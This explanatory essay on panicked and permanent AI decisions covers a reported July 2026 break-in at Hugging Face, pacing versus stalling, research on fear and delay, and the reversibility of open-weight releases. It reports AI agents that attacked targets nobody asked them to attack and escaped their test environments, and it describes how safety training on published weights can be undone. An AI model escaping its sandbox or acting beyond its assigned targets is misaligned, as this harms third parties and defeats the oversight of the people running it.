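# Permanent AI decisions made in temporary panic: how real the risk is, and how to slow decisions without stalling them

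## The worry and what it assumes

Governments, companies and voters are making choices about artificial intelligence (AI) that may last for decades, and they make some of them soon after a scare. People who agree on little else about AI worry that these choices will outlast the scare. Some fear hasty restriction, such as a ban that a legislature passes after an accident and never repeals. Others fear hasty release, where a company publishes a powerful system because a rival is about to do the same, and then cannot take it back.

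Panic, in this argument, means fear that makes people decide faster or more drastically than the evidence and the real deadline require. Urgency means there is a real deadline, after which acting would achieve less or nothing. A surgeon with a bleeding patient faces urgency but can act without panic. A permanent decision is one that is impossible to undo, or far harder to undo than to make, so permanence comes in degrees.

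### What there is to decide, and who decides it

A present-day AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. To train the model, a computer repeatedly runs it on vast amounts of text and other data, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest general capability reached so far, takes many specialised chips and a great deal of money, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

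Deployment means putting the model to use, either internally, where only the developer's own staff and software use it, or by releasing it to the public. A public release can offer either hosted access or open weights. With hosted access, the model stays on computers the developer controls and customers send it requests, so the developer can tighten the safeguards later or switch the model off. With open weights, the developer publishes the numbers that make up the model, and anyone can copy, run and alter them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), both fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, point out in *The Next Mythos Moments* that attackers can then remove the developer's safeguards. They also think that some of the most serious future risks may come from internal use, which a government review before public release would miss.

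Developers decide what to train, how to use it and whether to release it. Organisations that adopt AI, such as hospitals and banks, decide how much of their work to hand over to it and how many of their old arrangements to keep. Governments can forbid a release, require tests, buy systems for their own use or stop chip exports. Any of them can rush, whether to advance AI or to restrict it.

### Why the matter is pressing in late 2026

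The present alarm stems mainly from an incident in July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out many steps on their own towards a goal) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged the incident on 21 July. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, as Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). But he feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, and he asked the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind posted their support, according to Mondaq, while President Trump called such warnings a hoax. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections,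 as Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. Two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI will harm society more than help it, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. AI drove few votes, however. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes a Republican pollster who found AI at the bottom of his list, at one percent of what drove votes, but also found that voters wanted a crackdown on AI companies. The new Congress will therefore face pressure to act on a subject that few people voted on.

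Observers drew opposite lessons from the July break-in. Amodei took it as a reason to slow down. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, focused on the defence. Hugging Face had first turned to a commercial frontier model for help, but the model's safety guardrails got in the way, and a Chinese open model then did the job. CEPA concluded that Brussels and Washington should not rush into laws that might delay the models defenders need. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs before the break-in that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. A more nervous company might have caught the problem sooner, which suggests that fear is not always harmful.

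### The four premises

The argument belongs to no single author. Different writers hold different parts of it, often for opposite purposes. Written out in full, it runs:

1. Fear and haste make decisions worse.
2. Some of the decisions that people make in fear and haste are hard to undo.
3. People are making decisions about AI in that way now.
4. A slower procedure would produce better decisions at an acceptable price.

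The most familiar part of the worry is that fear makes for bad decisions. In *Beware of panic policies*, Frazier (2026) wants lawmakers to resist the temptation "to move fast and ban things" when panic is highest and the public is demanding action. But if panic means deciding faster or more drastically than the situation requires, then it makes decisions worse almost by definition. The premise is informative only if fear tends to push people past what the deadline demands, and useful only if someone can notice this at the time. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest one way haste does damage, which they call "governance by streetlight". Officials who decide on the spur of the moment act on whatever has come to their attention, and the risks that developers manage to conceal stay unregulated.

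Writers disagree about which decisions are hard to undo. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, published an essay arguing against hasty AI laws because regulatory mistakes become hard to change and keep obstructing innovation long after the technology has changed. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry more about open weights and chip exports, because officials may have no way to fix a mistake once a developer has published a model or the chips have left the country.

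But the argument needs decisions that are both hurried and permanent, and the obvious examples tend to be one or the other. In June 2026 the Trump administration banned worldwide access to Mythos, a powerful cybersecurity model from Anthropic, less than two weeks after it had settled on a voluntary scheme for reviewing new models. The ban looks hasty, but officials lifted it by the end of the month. Chip exports are much closer to permanent, but Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe them as choices that look commercially sensible at the time and that governments make months or years before any crisis, so governments can get them wrong without panicking. The June ban may still have a lasting effect, since executives who watched the government improvise might hesitate to report a dangerous capability in their next model. The seriousness of the worry depends largely on how many AI decisions are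 both panicked and permanent, which is still an open question.

Showing that people are deciding about AI in a panic is also harder than it looks. Frazier thought in January that many state legislators were doing so. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, two members of the House of Representatives unveiled an AI bill the next day, and a writer at Lawfare judged that Washington cared less about how the break-in had happened than about seizing the moment. But a bill that appears one day after an incident must have been mostly written before it, so the timing is better evidence of opportunism than of panic. Opportunism is risky too, because even if a bill's drafters were calm, frightened legislators may vote for it and may read it less closely than they would have in a quiet month.

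Some of the panic has so far appeared only in public debate, not in any decision. Joe Buccino, a retired US Army colonel, complained in RealClearWorld in February that the loudest warnings about AI never specify how the harm would come about. He also wrote that AI has no agency and that its risks come from human misuse, inadequate testing and bad market incentives. The July break-in fits his point about testing but fits poorly with his claim about agency, since the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. It also gave the people issuing warnings a specific case to cite. Buccino's recommendations hold up better than his diagnosis. He opposes panic but still wants mandatory testing before federal agencies buy high-risk AI systems, outside audits, and oversight by regulators who know each sector.

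The claim that a slower procedure would do better has some support from *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law-journal article that disputes the common view that rapid technological change demands equally rapid lawmaking. FEE's *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (2026), a reply to a letter in which prominent economists declared "We Must Act Now", goes further. If its title is right, a careful procedure for choosing a response is wasted effort. From the opposite direction, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a wise tree who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. On that view, the procedure is already far too slow.

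Leicht and Phillips-Robins would avoid part of this dispute by preparing earlier instead of deciding later. They want the US government to hire technical staff and work out how to evaluate open models now, so that quick decisions in a crisis depend less on guesswork. Preparation matters most where the remedy is slow. Defenders can patch software within weeks of learning about a flaw, but vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment have long lead times. If this kind of preparation works, it is an alternative to delay as well as a complement, because it would improve decisions without postponing them. It does not help in a crisis that no one prepared for, where the case for a slower procedure has to be judged on its own merits.

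### Telling pacing from stalling

"A slower procedure" can describe a sixty-day safety review or a committee that never reports. Pacing means slowing a decision or a development for a stated purpose, with a stated way for the delay to end. Stalling is delay without an end date, a question to be answered or anyone obliged to decide. Five questions separate the two, and they work for any delay, whoever proposes it:

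1. What stops, and what continues?
2. What is to be learned in the meantime?
3. Who decides at the end?
4. By when?
5. What happens if nobody decides?

Suppose a developer finishes a model and announces that it will hold the model back until it is safe. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the delay will last a week or forever, or what would end it. Now suppose the developer instead postpones public release for sixty days, allows internal use only under stated limits, and has outside examiners measure whether the model tries to escape from test environments. It names the executive who will decide on the sixtieth day, and says that if she hasn't decided by then, the model stays in-house and the matter goes to the board within a month. Critics may still think sixty days is too long or the examiners are too friendly, but they now have specific terms to criticise.

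The most revealing question about a delay is often what continues during it. Underhill (2026) reported in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* that the July break-in happened during testing, and that the model that drove most of it was an internal research model OpenAI never intended to release to the public. A delay to public release of any length would not have prevented it. Pacing, as Amodei uses the word, does not halt training. It is meant to give companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm that they are.

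Proposals to pause AI go back to 2023, but Amodei thinks they made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. There was no good answer to the question "What would you do with the extra time?" He believes there is one now, since current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He also runs a company that would have to follow the resulting rules, as would its competitors, so he has a stake in which delays are considered useful. In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, Esmer and Ozel (2026) call for a standardised, independently verified system to track the harms that AI does. Without some measurement of this sort, a delay can end without anyone having learned anything.

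A delay also needs someone with the authority to end it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear a government review with unknown standards, obscure rules and contested legal authority. A developer under such a review would not know whose approval it needed or when to expect an answer, and might reasonably suspect that good relations with officials mattered more than safety.

What happens to a ban if the legislature does nothing determines which side has to win the next vote. Supporters must win it if the ban lapses unless renewed, and opponents must win it if the ban stays in force until repealed. The outcome that needs no vote has a large advantage in the US Congress because, as NDTV Profit's report notes, a determined opponent can block or dilute a bill much more easily than its advocates can pass one.

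The same questions apply to people who want to delay regulation until the evidence is better. While a legislature waits, developers keep training and releasing models. Waiting may still be the right choice, but a legislator who chooses it should be able to say what evidence would change her mind and when she will reconsider, just as a developer who holds back a model should.

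## What fear and time pressure do to decisions

The argument assumes that fear and haste make decisions worse. Psychologists have tested parts of this assumption for decades, and their results support the narrower claim that frightened people tend to expect more harm. Frightened people do not reliably act more drastically. When people do act more drastically, several studies suggest that anger is the likelier cause.

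### Panic, alarm and moral panic

Alarm is justified when it is in proportion to the evidence, as when someone smells gas and leaves the building at once. Justified alarm can still lead to a panicked decision. For example, legislators may be right that a technology is dangerous and then vote for a bad bill because no other bill was ready.

A moral panic happens to a society. The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term famous in 1972 with a book on the mods and rockers, two British youth groups whose seaside fights filled the newspapers in the 1960s. He argued that in a moral panic the press, campaigners and officials come to treat some group or condition as a threat to society's values and exaggerate how serious, typical or inevitable the harm is. Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda later listed five features of a moral panic: concern, hostility towards a group, wide agreement that the threat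 is real, concern out of proportion to the harm, and a tendency to vanish as quickly as it came. They thought the concept depended on the disproportion.

Applying that test requires an independent measure of the harm. Cohen had one because he could compare the mods and rockers with the young men who had brawled at resorts and after football matches throughout the 1950s, and he concluded that the new fights were no different. Nobody has a comparable baseline for what a swarm of AI agents might do next year. Anyone who calls the fear of AI disproportionate is therefore relying on an estimate of the danger, and people disagree about that estimate.

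A moral panic can also form around a real threat. In the 1980s, British sociologists held a meeting titled "AIDS: The Latest Moral Panic". They had reason to, since newspapers were calling the disease a "gay plague". But AIDS went on to kill tens of millions of people, and it would have been a terrible mistake to stop worrying about it because it was the subject of a moral panic.

### How an alarm spreads

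Large numbers of people can come to share an exaggerated fear without any of them being foolish. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains this through the availability heuristic and two kinds of social influence. The heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of an example.

Suppose an AI system causes a blackout in one city. A legislator who knows little about AI hears several colleagues call for a ban, assumes they know something she doesn't, and adopts their view. An informational cascade occurs when many people do this in turn. Another legislator has read the incident report and thinks the ban is pointless, but he keeps quiet or votes for it to avoid looking careless. If many others do the same, the result is a reputational cascade. Meanwhile, every speech reminds the public of the blackout,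 which makes another one seem more likely and brings in more supporters. Kuran and Sunstein call the combined process an availability cascade.

The first legislator is acting sensibly, since she has little information of her own and other people's opinions are usually worth something. But the tenth person to join a cascade adds no evidence, even though outsiders seem to see ten separate judgements. People with good private information may hold out, but only if they are willing to speak up.

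Anyone who understands the process can try to set it off. Kuran and Sunstein call such people availability entrepreneurs and find them on every side. Environmental groups publicised Chernobyl and Three Mile Island to win tighter regulation, and corporations publicised enormous punitive damages awards to win limits on lawsuits. These campaigns often do good by rousing the public to debate a long-neglected problem. They can also produce expensive mistakes. Kuran and Sunstein's examples include the reactions to the chemical waste at Love Canal, to Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples, and to the crash of TWA Flight 800. True beliefs can spread in the same way as false ones, so an observer who spots a cascade still has to find out whether the fear is correct.

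To remedy this, Kuran and Sunstein want to insulate civil servants more from sudden public demands and give the public an easy-to-use scientific database on risks. Siddiqui, in *availability cascades*, uses sharks to illustrate a democratic objection. If people agree that death by shark is worse than death in a car crash, perhaps a government should spend more on preventing shark deaths than their number alone would justify. That seems fair if people know the numbers and still dread sharks more, but much less fair if they dread sharks because a cascade has misled them about the numbers. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Kuran and Sunstein accept that policy should reflect people's considered values, including how much uncertainty they can tolerate.

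Cascades can presumably spread reassurance too. Kuran and Sunstein describe local cascades, which stay within one place or group. An AI company in the week before a launch seems a likely place for one. An engineer who doubts that the model is safe may assume that her calmer colleagues have seen better data, or she may not want to be the person who held up the release.

### Fear raises estimates of risk, but its effect on choices is less clear

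In a 1983 experiment, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky gave people newspaper stories meant to put them in a good or bad mood, then asked them to estimate how many people die each year from various causes. The people in a bad mood gave higher estimates. Lerner and Keltner (2000), in *Beyond valence*, thought "bad mood" was too crude a category because it covers both fear and anger. Frightened people feel uncertain and not in control, while angry people feel sure of what happened and able to do something about it. Lerner and Keltner proposed that each emotion affects how people judge new situations, even unrelated ones, until the problem that caused it is resolved. Fear should therefore make people see more risk, and anger less. In their first test, fearful people judged future events more pessimistically and angry people more optimistically.

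Lerner and Keltner went further in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), which reports four studies. In the first, people chose between two programmes to fight a disease, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. Fearful people leaned towards certainty and angry people towards the gamble, whether the results were described as lives saved or lives lost. The next two studies asked people how likely various events were to happen to them. Fearful people were again more pessimistic than angry people, and the gap was much wider for events that are hard to predict or control. The fourth study induced the emotions, to check that fear causes pessimism rather than just occurring alongside it.

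This work became very influential, but it seems nobody published a direct replication for two decades. *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendic and Feldman, 2025) repeated the first three studies with 780 Americans recruited online. There was some reason to doubt the original results, because a few had fallen just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance and the third study had compared people with extreme scores instead of using the whole range. Lu and colleagues submitted their plan for review before collecting any data, and recruited enough people to detect a correlation as weak as 0.12.

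The theory held up for people's optimism about risk in general, for good events and for ambiguous events, but not for bad events or for the choice between certainty and a gamble. The editor who oversaw the review titled the verdict *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework* (Chambers, 2024). *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter #772* offers one possible explanation for the failed choice task, which is that living through Covid-19 may have changed how people read a question about a deadly disease. The replication left out the study that induced emotions, so its results cannot show that fear causes pessimism.

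This is a problem for the premise, because governments and companies make choices, and the replication failed for choices. Bad events are also the ones that matter most in a debate about danger. There is reasonable evidence that fear makes people more pessimistic about the future, but much less that this pessimism changes their decisions.

### What frightened Americans wanted in 2001

Most of the evidence from outside the laboratory comes from the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) describes a survey that November of a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88, who answered through WebTV sets in their homes. The survey was partly an experiment, for which the researchers picked news clips that provoked either fear or anger, according to a first-hand account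 in *Security Perception* (Schneier, 2008). Unlike most laboratory subjects, the respondents already knew a lot about the topic and had strong feelings about it.

*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* found that fear raised people's estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the opposite. This was true whether clips induced the emotion or respondents already felt it. But ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) reported that angry people supported tougher policies than frightened people did, even though they thought further attacks less likely.

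*Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies* (Huddy, Feldman and colleagues, 2005) used a national telephone survey to separate the feeling of anxiety from the belief that there is a threat. People who saw a serious threat wanted retaliation. Anxious people were more averse to risk, which could make them less willing to support dangerous military action. If this carries over to AI, drastic measures after an incident may come more from anger at a company than from fear of its product, and it would be wrong to call them panic.

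Fischhoff and colleagues found that living within 100 miles of the World Trade Center affected people's estimates of terrorist risks but not their estimates of everyday risks such as other violent crime. The fear did not make everything look dangerous, and people seem to have been drawing on what was near them more than panicking blindly.

Avoiding one danger can expose people to another. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans than usual died on the roads in the year after the September 11 attacks because people drove to avoid flying. The figure depends on how many would have died without the attacks, which nobody can observe, but long journeys are more dangerous by car than by plane, even though driving frightens people less.

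In AI decisions, acting and waiting often both carry danger. A developer who fears an accident may think it safer to delay, while one who fears that a less careful rival will get there first may think it safer to release. The experiments on fear and risk aversion do not let us predict whether a frightened executive will delay or release.

### Hurry, stress and a ten-minute pause

Time pressure and stress can affect decisions in different ways. In experiments published in 2013, Martin Kocher, Julius Pahlke and Stefan Trautmann found that time pressure made little difference when people chose between possible gains, but made them more cautious when every option was a loss. A 2016 meta-analysis by Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand found that stressed people took more risks and made somewhat worse choices, though the effect was small on average. Stress might therefore lead an official to take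 slightly more risks, while time pressure might make officials slightly more cautious if all their options are bad.

The most striking result on delay comes from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Responders commonly reject very low offers, even though they lose money by doing so. In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2010) ran the game for 10 euros with 168 students in Maastricht. Half of the responders decided as soon as they saw the offer. The others first spent about ten minutes filling in a questionnaire.

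| Offer | Accepted at once | Accepted after about ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 euro | 0% | 66% |
| 2 euros | 16% | 75% |

The delay did not significantly change how people answered higher offers. The topic of the questionnaire, whether favourite colours, social justice or logic puzzles, didn't matter either, so the effect seems to come from the delay itself. But each group had only 42 responders, and only some of them received a low offer, so these percentages describe a small number of people.

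*Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2008) reports a much smaller effect from a much larger experiment, a simplified version run online with 1,250 participants. Responders gave an answer and then learned that they could change it 24 hours later. Among those playing for cash who had received an unfair offer, 43 percent rejected it at first and 39 percent still did a day later. Others played for tickets in a lottery with 500-euro prizes, which the researchers used to imitate high stakes. In that group, rejections fell from 28 to 21 percent, a statistically significant drop.

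The Maastricht students waited before giving any answer, while the internet players had already given one and would have had to reverse it. People may dislike reversing themselves. If so, a pause would help more before a minister or chief executive announces a position than afterwards. Neither experiment tested this directly.

Bieleke, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2017) cite further studies in which hurried people accept fewer unfair offers and people who have to pause accept more. All of this evidence concerns anger at an unfair offer, not fear of a danger. It is also unclear whether the slower answer is better. A responder who rejects one euro gives up money to punish a greedy proposer, and some people would call that principled. Grimm and Mengel ask whether the quick or the slow answer shows what a person really wants. Their experiment is good evidence that a short delay can change decisions,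 but weaker evidence that it improves them. The field studies of waiting periods, discussed later, are a better guide to whether delay improves decisions.

### Crowds, cabinets and students

Sociologists who study fires, floods and earthquakes have long found that mass panic is rare. Even after the September 2001 attacks, only a minority of Americans reported high anxiety, according to Huddy and colleagues. This is a good reason for officials not to hide bad news for fear of public panic. It does less to weaken the worry about AI, which concerns a few people with the power to make a lasting decision, such as legislators who can rush a bill through while voters stay calm.

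Students and survey respondents are also a poor stand-in for cabinets and company boards. Lerner has run experiments with military and national-security experts as well as civilians, according to WVXU (2015), which partly answers the concern about expertise. But a cabinet has staff who can check claims and members who want different things, and both should dampen the effect of one minister's fear. Its members also have reputations to protect with each other and with voters, a pressure that someone answering a survey alone at home hardly feels. The experiments may therefore overstate the effect of private emotion on official decisions and understate the effect of conformity.

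### Who gets to call it panic

Some writers on technology policy call a moral panic about a new technology a "technopanic." A real example comes from the 1950s, when the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham claimed that comic books were a major cause of juvenile delinquency. Congress held hearings, and the industry adopted a code that limited what comics could show and drove many publishers and illustrators out of business. The code lasted, in looser form, until 2011.

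Critics of the label object that it lets people dismiss a warning without examining it. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three manifesto-like texts on AI, including one by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In their reading, he treats concerns about inequality, ethics and precaution as ideological or irrational, and often dismisses critics as Luddites or communists. But they also think that predictions of human extinction draw attention from present harms to speculative ones.

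In *Availability Cascades*, Andreessen calls Kuran and Sunstein's idea the most important he has encountered in twenty years. He introduces it with a line from H. L. Mencken about politicians who scare the public with hobgoblins, most of them imaginary. But Kuran and Sunstein wrote that availability campaigns often benefit society, and they included corporations among their examples of who runs them. Their theory applies equally to investors promoting a hopeful story about AI and campaigners promoting a frightening one.

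A list of past technopanics is also a biased sample, because writers compile it from fears that turned out to be unfounded. When people heed a warning in time, there may be no disaster to remember. The list shows that societies can badly overreact to a new technology, but not how often they do.

### Telling panic from alarm before the outcome is known

Calling something a panic is easy once everyone knows how it ended. The research suggests a few signs that an observer could check beforehand, though none is conclusive:

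- The people who want to hurry can name the deadline and say what will be lost after it.
- Concern is rising because of new evidence, and not because more people are repeating the same story.
- The remedy would have prevented the incident that prompted it, or something like it.
- Informed people can object without being treated as reckless or disloyal.

It helps to write the answers down at the time. In *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (2005), Fischhoff and his colleagues report that risk estimates in a national sample changed between late 2001 and late 2002, in line with people's own experiences. When the study came out, Medical News Today (2005) quoted Fischhoff's advice to judge past decisions from historical records instead of memory.

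Amodei's call to slow down after the July break-in is a hard case because the danger he describes has not happened. His deadline of six to twelve months is specific enough to criticise, but it is his own forecast, and a slowdown would make it hard to check. If companies slow down and nothing happens, his supporters will credit the slowdown and his critics will say there was never any danger.

The evidence behind his concern was new, and people did not need a cascade to believe it, but it came from one incident, and CEPA drew a different lesson from that incident. His remedy, slower development monitored by outside evaluators, fits the incident fairly well because it would also affect models that a company only tests internally.

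Dissent was plainly possible, since the president called such warnings a hoax. The quick support from rival AI companies is harder to interpret. Their leaders have private information about their own models, so they were probably not just copying Amodei's beliefs, but some may have thought it would look bad to disagree. On balance, this looks like alarm rather than panic, and the forecast is its weakest part. Amodei's commercial interest in the rules that might follow would be a reason for caution even if he were calm.

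## What makes an AI decision hard to reverse

A panicked decision does limited damage if someone can reverse it within weeks, as US officials did with the June ban on Mythos. To judge how permanent a decision is, it helps to ask whether anyone can undo it, what that would cost, how long it would take, and who would have to agree.

A decision can be hard to reverse even when reversing it costs little. Repealing a bad rule may cost almost nothing but take five years, and if the rule does most of its harm in the first two, it is effectively permanent. A decision is also harder to reverse than the cost of reversing it suggests if the only people who can do so benefit from it.

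### Copies that nobody can recall

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case of an irreversible release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can keep a model on its own servers and publish it later, but cannot make it private again after that. Several of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models, so they have little reason to exaggerate the problem.

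Deleting a released AI model only partly reverses its release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that removing a model from hosting sites can deter many casual users, but determined people can find a copy saved or posted elsewhere. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that when someone publishes a version with the refusals removed, other people repackage it 2.4 times on average, and those copies survive if a site deletes the original. Developers also cannot list every descendant of a model. Hugging Face held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026), which also cites an earlier count in which more than 60 percent had no record of the model they came from.

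The developer can no longer withdraw or repair the model, since users can ignore any fix it publishes. The safeguards are also easy to remove. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training, and other research in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Once one skilled team has done this, it can publish the result for everyone else. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, since nobody can restore an ability the model never learned, but a user can still supply the missing information through a search tool.

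Publishing a model is not always dangerous. If people can already get an equally capable model cheaply, another one adds little risk, although small additions can add up over many releases. The largest models also need expensive hardware and expertise to run and alter, which keeps most people from misusing them. The benefits of publishing are as hard to reverse as the risks. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines can keep using it even if the supplier withdraws it, and researchers can keep studying it for as long as they like.

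This source of lock-in has the strongest evidence. We would expect it because copying is easy, and researchers have observed the copies.

### Money, habits and lost skills

Sunk investment is a weaker barrier to reversing a decision. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes how AI depends on long-lived, expensive infrastructure and complex supply chains, which create inertia. Money that an owner cannot recover affects what she does next, even though in principle it should not. Owners keep using a finished building partly because that is cheaper than putting up a different one, and partly because they are reluctant to tell investors that the building was a mistake.

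Railways are the usual example of path dependence, in which earlier choices steer later ones. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, writes that Britain settled a fight over incompatible track widths by setting a standard width in the Gauge Act of 1846. That width later replaced more than twenty others in the United States, helped by the Union's victory in the Civil War, and American railway companies gave up widths they had already paid for. This history supports the claim that equipment entrenches choices, but it also shows that enough pressure can reverse them. AI chips go out of date much faster than rails, which should make them easier to abandon.

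An organisation can also lose the ability to work without AI. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper by Kim, Lee and colleagues, argues that this kind of dependence is already emerging in individuals, societies and countries, but it reasons from scenarios rather than measurements. The evidence is better for individuals. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites medical studies in which relying on AI diagnosis made practitioners worse at working alone. It also makes a plausible prediction that if AI takes over all the basic scanning and log analysis in a cybersecurity team, junior staff will lose the work they learn from, and eventually there will be no experts left who could step in when the AI fails.

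### Laws, lobbies and rivals

A law without an end date can outlive the majority that passed it, and companies adapt to it in the meantime. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, expects firms to design AI products to fit the law's risk categories. Paz also thinks a rule's timing matters as much as its content, because later adjustments may not undo the course it sets. The paper argues for these claims but contains no data.

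Decisions also give some people a reason to defend them. Once a law requires outside audits of AI models, the auditors will defend it, and so may large developers that have already paid to comply and want smaller rivals to face the same costs. Jedlička imagines a similar bloc forming around AI itself, made up of companies, workers and suppliers whose income depends on its growth. But he also expects people who lose jobs or autonomy to AI to organise against it, and sees strikes over AI in the creative industries as an early sign. Interest groups that oppose a decision can make it easier to reverse, and nobody can yet tell which side will be stronger.

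A decision can become harder to reverse once rivals copy it. Suppose a developer releases a risky model and two competitors rush out their own. If the developer then withdrew its model, it would lose customers and improve safety only a little, because the competitors' models would still be available. A government that loosens a rule to attract investment can face the same problem once neighbouring countries loosen theirs. This argument rests on incentives, so it is weaker if the rivals can agree to reverse course together.

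### Eight decisions, from hardest to easiest to undo

The times in this table are rough judgements, and the order would change with the details of a case.

| Decision | Who could undo it | How fast | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing open weights | Nobody | Never | No price would recover every copy |
| Letting a new model help build its successor | The developer | Days at first, longer with each generation | Redoing the work while rivals move ahead |
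| Replacing a department with AI | The employer | Months at first, later years | Rehiring and retraining |
| Passing a statute without an end date | The legislature | Weeks to decades | Winning the votes |
| Building a data centre | The owner | Months to years | Money already spent |
| Joining a treaty | Each member, for itself | Often months | Other countries' reactions |
| Issuing an executive order | The president | A day | Disruption for those who complied |
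| Releasing a model through the company's own servers | The developer | Hours | Lost revenue and stranded customers |

Building a successor is the hardest decision to classify as reversible or irreversible. A new model might write code for the next one, produce its training data or help to test it. For one generation, this is probably easy to reverse, because a developer that dislikes the result can delete the successor and go back to the older model, provided it kept the older model and the successor has not escaped its control.

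Flaws may pass from one AI model to the next. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) explains that a model made by further training an existing one inherits its weaknesses. An attack tuned to the original model works better on the new model than an attack tuned to an unrelated one. A successor trained from scratch doesn't inherit the original's weights, so the finding applies to it only by analogy. But Jedlička also thinks early choices about training data and safety rules can leave traces in later models. A developer who discovers a flaw after four generations may have to work out which generation it came from, and by then its staff may no longer understand all the code. This risk's place in the table rests mostly on argument, and it would drop several rows if developers kept good records and could rebuild each generation without the last.

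The replaced department ranks so high in the table because replacing it can become hard to reverse without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose an insurer hands its claims department to an AI system and dismisses the staff. In the first month it could hire most of them back, but three years later they have other jobs and nobody has trained their successors. A competent newcomer could learn some of what they knew, such as the quirks of a computer system. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) argues that other knowledge exists only in a relationship, such as a cancer doctor's understanding of what a particular patient means by quality of life, and that writing it down destroys it. A department that depended on such knowledge would have to rebuild it client by client. An insurer that kept a small human team would rank much lower in the table.

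How hard a statute is to repeal depends on the legislature. A British government with a solid majority can repeal an act within weeks, while a determined minority in the US Congress can often block a repeal. The statute row reflects the American case.

The decision to build a data centre is easier to reverse than the cost might suggest. The owner will not recover everything it spent, but it can sell the building or rent out the chips without a vote. It is also not tied to one use, because the same chips can train a dangerous model, test a safe one or handle a bank's paperwork.

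A treaty can be easy to leave even if it has no end date. In 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, yet any of them may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. An AI treaty might be just as easy to leave, but restoring it after it collapsed would be much harder, because other countries might by then have built what it forbade.

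An executive order is easier still to reverse, since a president can revoke it by signing another, as President Trump did in January 2025 with President Biden's order on AI. A hosted release is the easiest to reverse because the developer can switch the model off without asking anyone, but this holds only while the weights stay secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. If a thief published the weights, the release would become the hardest decision in the table to reverse.

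### Lasting harm from reversible decisions, and repeals of permanent ones

The effects of a decision can outlast the decision itself. Li gives the examples of a judge who publishes a sentence and a trader who executes a deal. Each takes only a few keystrokes, but no further keystroke can undo the consequences. If criminals use a hosted model to steal medical records, the developer can cut off their access within the hour, but the criminals will still have the records. Restrictions can also do lasting harm. Lifting a ban on a diagnostic tool does not help the patients whose illness the tool would have caught while it was banned.

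Some decisions are reversible, even though every decision has some lasting effect. When a decision is reversible, people can stop the harm from growing once they notice it. This helps a great deal when harm builds up slowly, but very little when it all happens on the first day. Someone who defends a hasty release by saying "we can always switch it off" therefore needs to explain how quickly the company would notice a problem.

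People also overestimate how permanent a law is when they judge by its text. In 1988 the US Congress expanded Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, to cover catastrophic illness, with no end date. It repealed most of the law the following year, after older people protested against the surtax that helped pay for it. The surtax gave them a reason to organise before some of the main benefits began. An AI law that imposes burdens well before it delivers benefits could be just as vulnerable to repeal.

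### Could advanced AI make lock-in permanent?

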